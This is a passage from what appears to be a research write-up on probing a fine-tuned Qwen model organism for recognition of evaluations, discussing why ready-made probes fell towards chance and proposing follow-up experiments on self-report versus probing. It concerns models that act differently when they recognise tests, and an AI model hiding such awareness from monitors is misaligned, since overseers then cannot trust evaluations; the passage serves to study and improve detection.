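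The way the researchers tested the detectors may explain some of the poor performance. Fine-tuning could have moved the relevant information to directions that the original Qwen didn't use. A probe trained on the organism's own activations, with the sign as its label, might do much better. The organism may also recognise some tests only while it reasons, after the position where the detectors worked best. But the probes' scores mostly fell towards chance as the reasoning went on.

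The probing task was easy in other respects, because the organism relied on conspicuous clues and was about to output a sign that it had recognised a test. An ordinary model that recognises tests more subtly and outputs no such sign could be harder to probe. The study therefore gives good reason not to trust a ready-made probe's result on a single prompt. It doesn't show that ordinary models' activations lack the information, because it covers one organism with one training recipe, and its label mostly tracks whether a question looks like a test.

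The study also doesn't show whether asking would work better, because the researchers put their question about evaluation to the oracle, not the organism. A further experiment could ask the organism after each reply whether it had been in a test, and score the self-report logit against the sign. This would show how well the organism's later answer matches what it signalled at the time. Training a probe on the same signs would then allow a comparison of asking and probing with identical labels.
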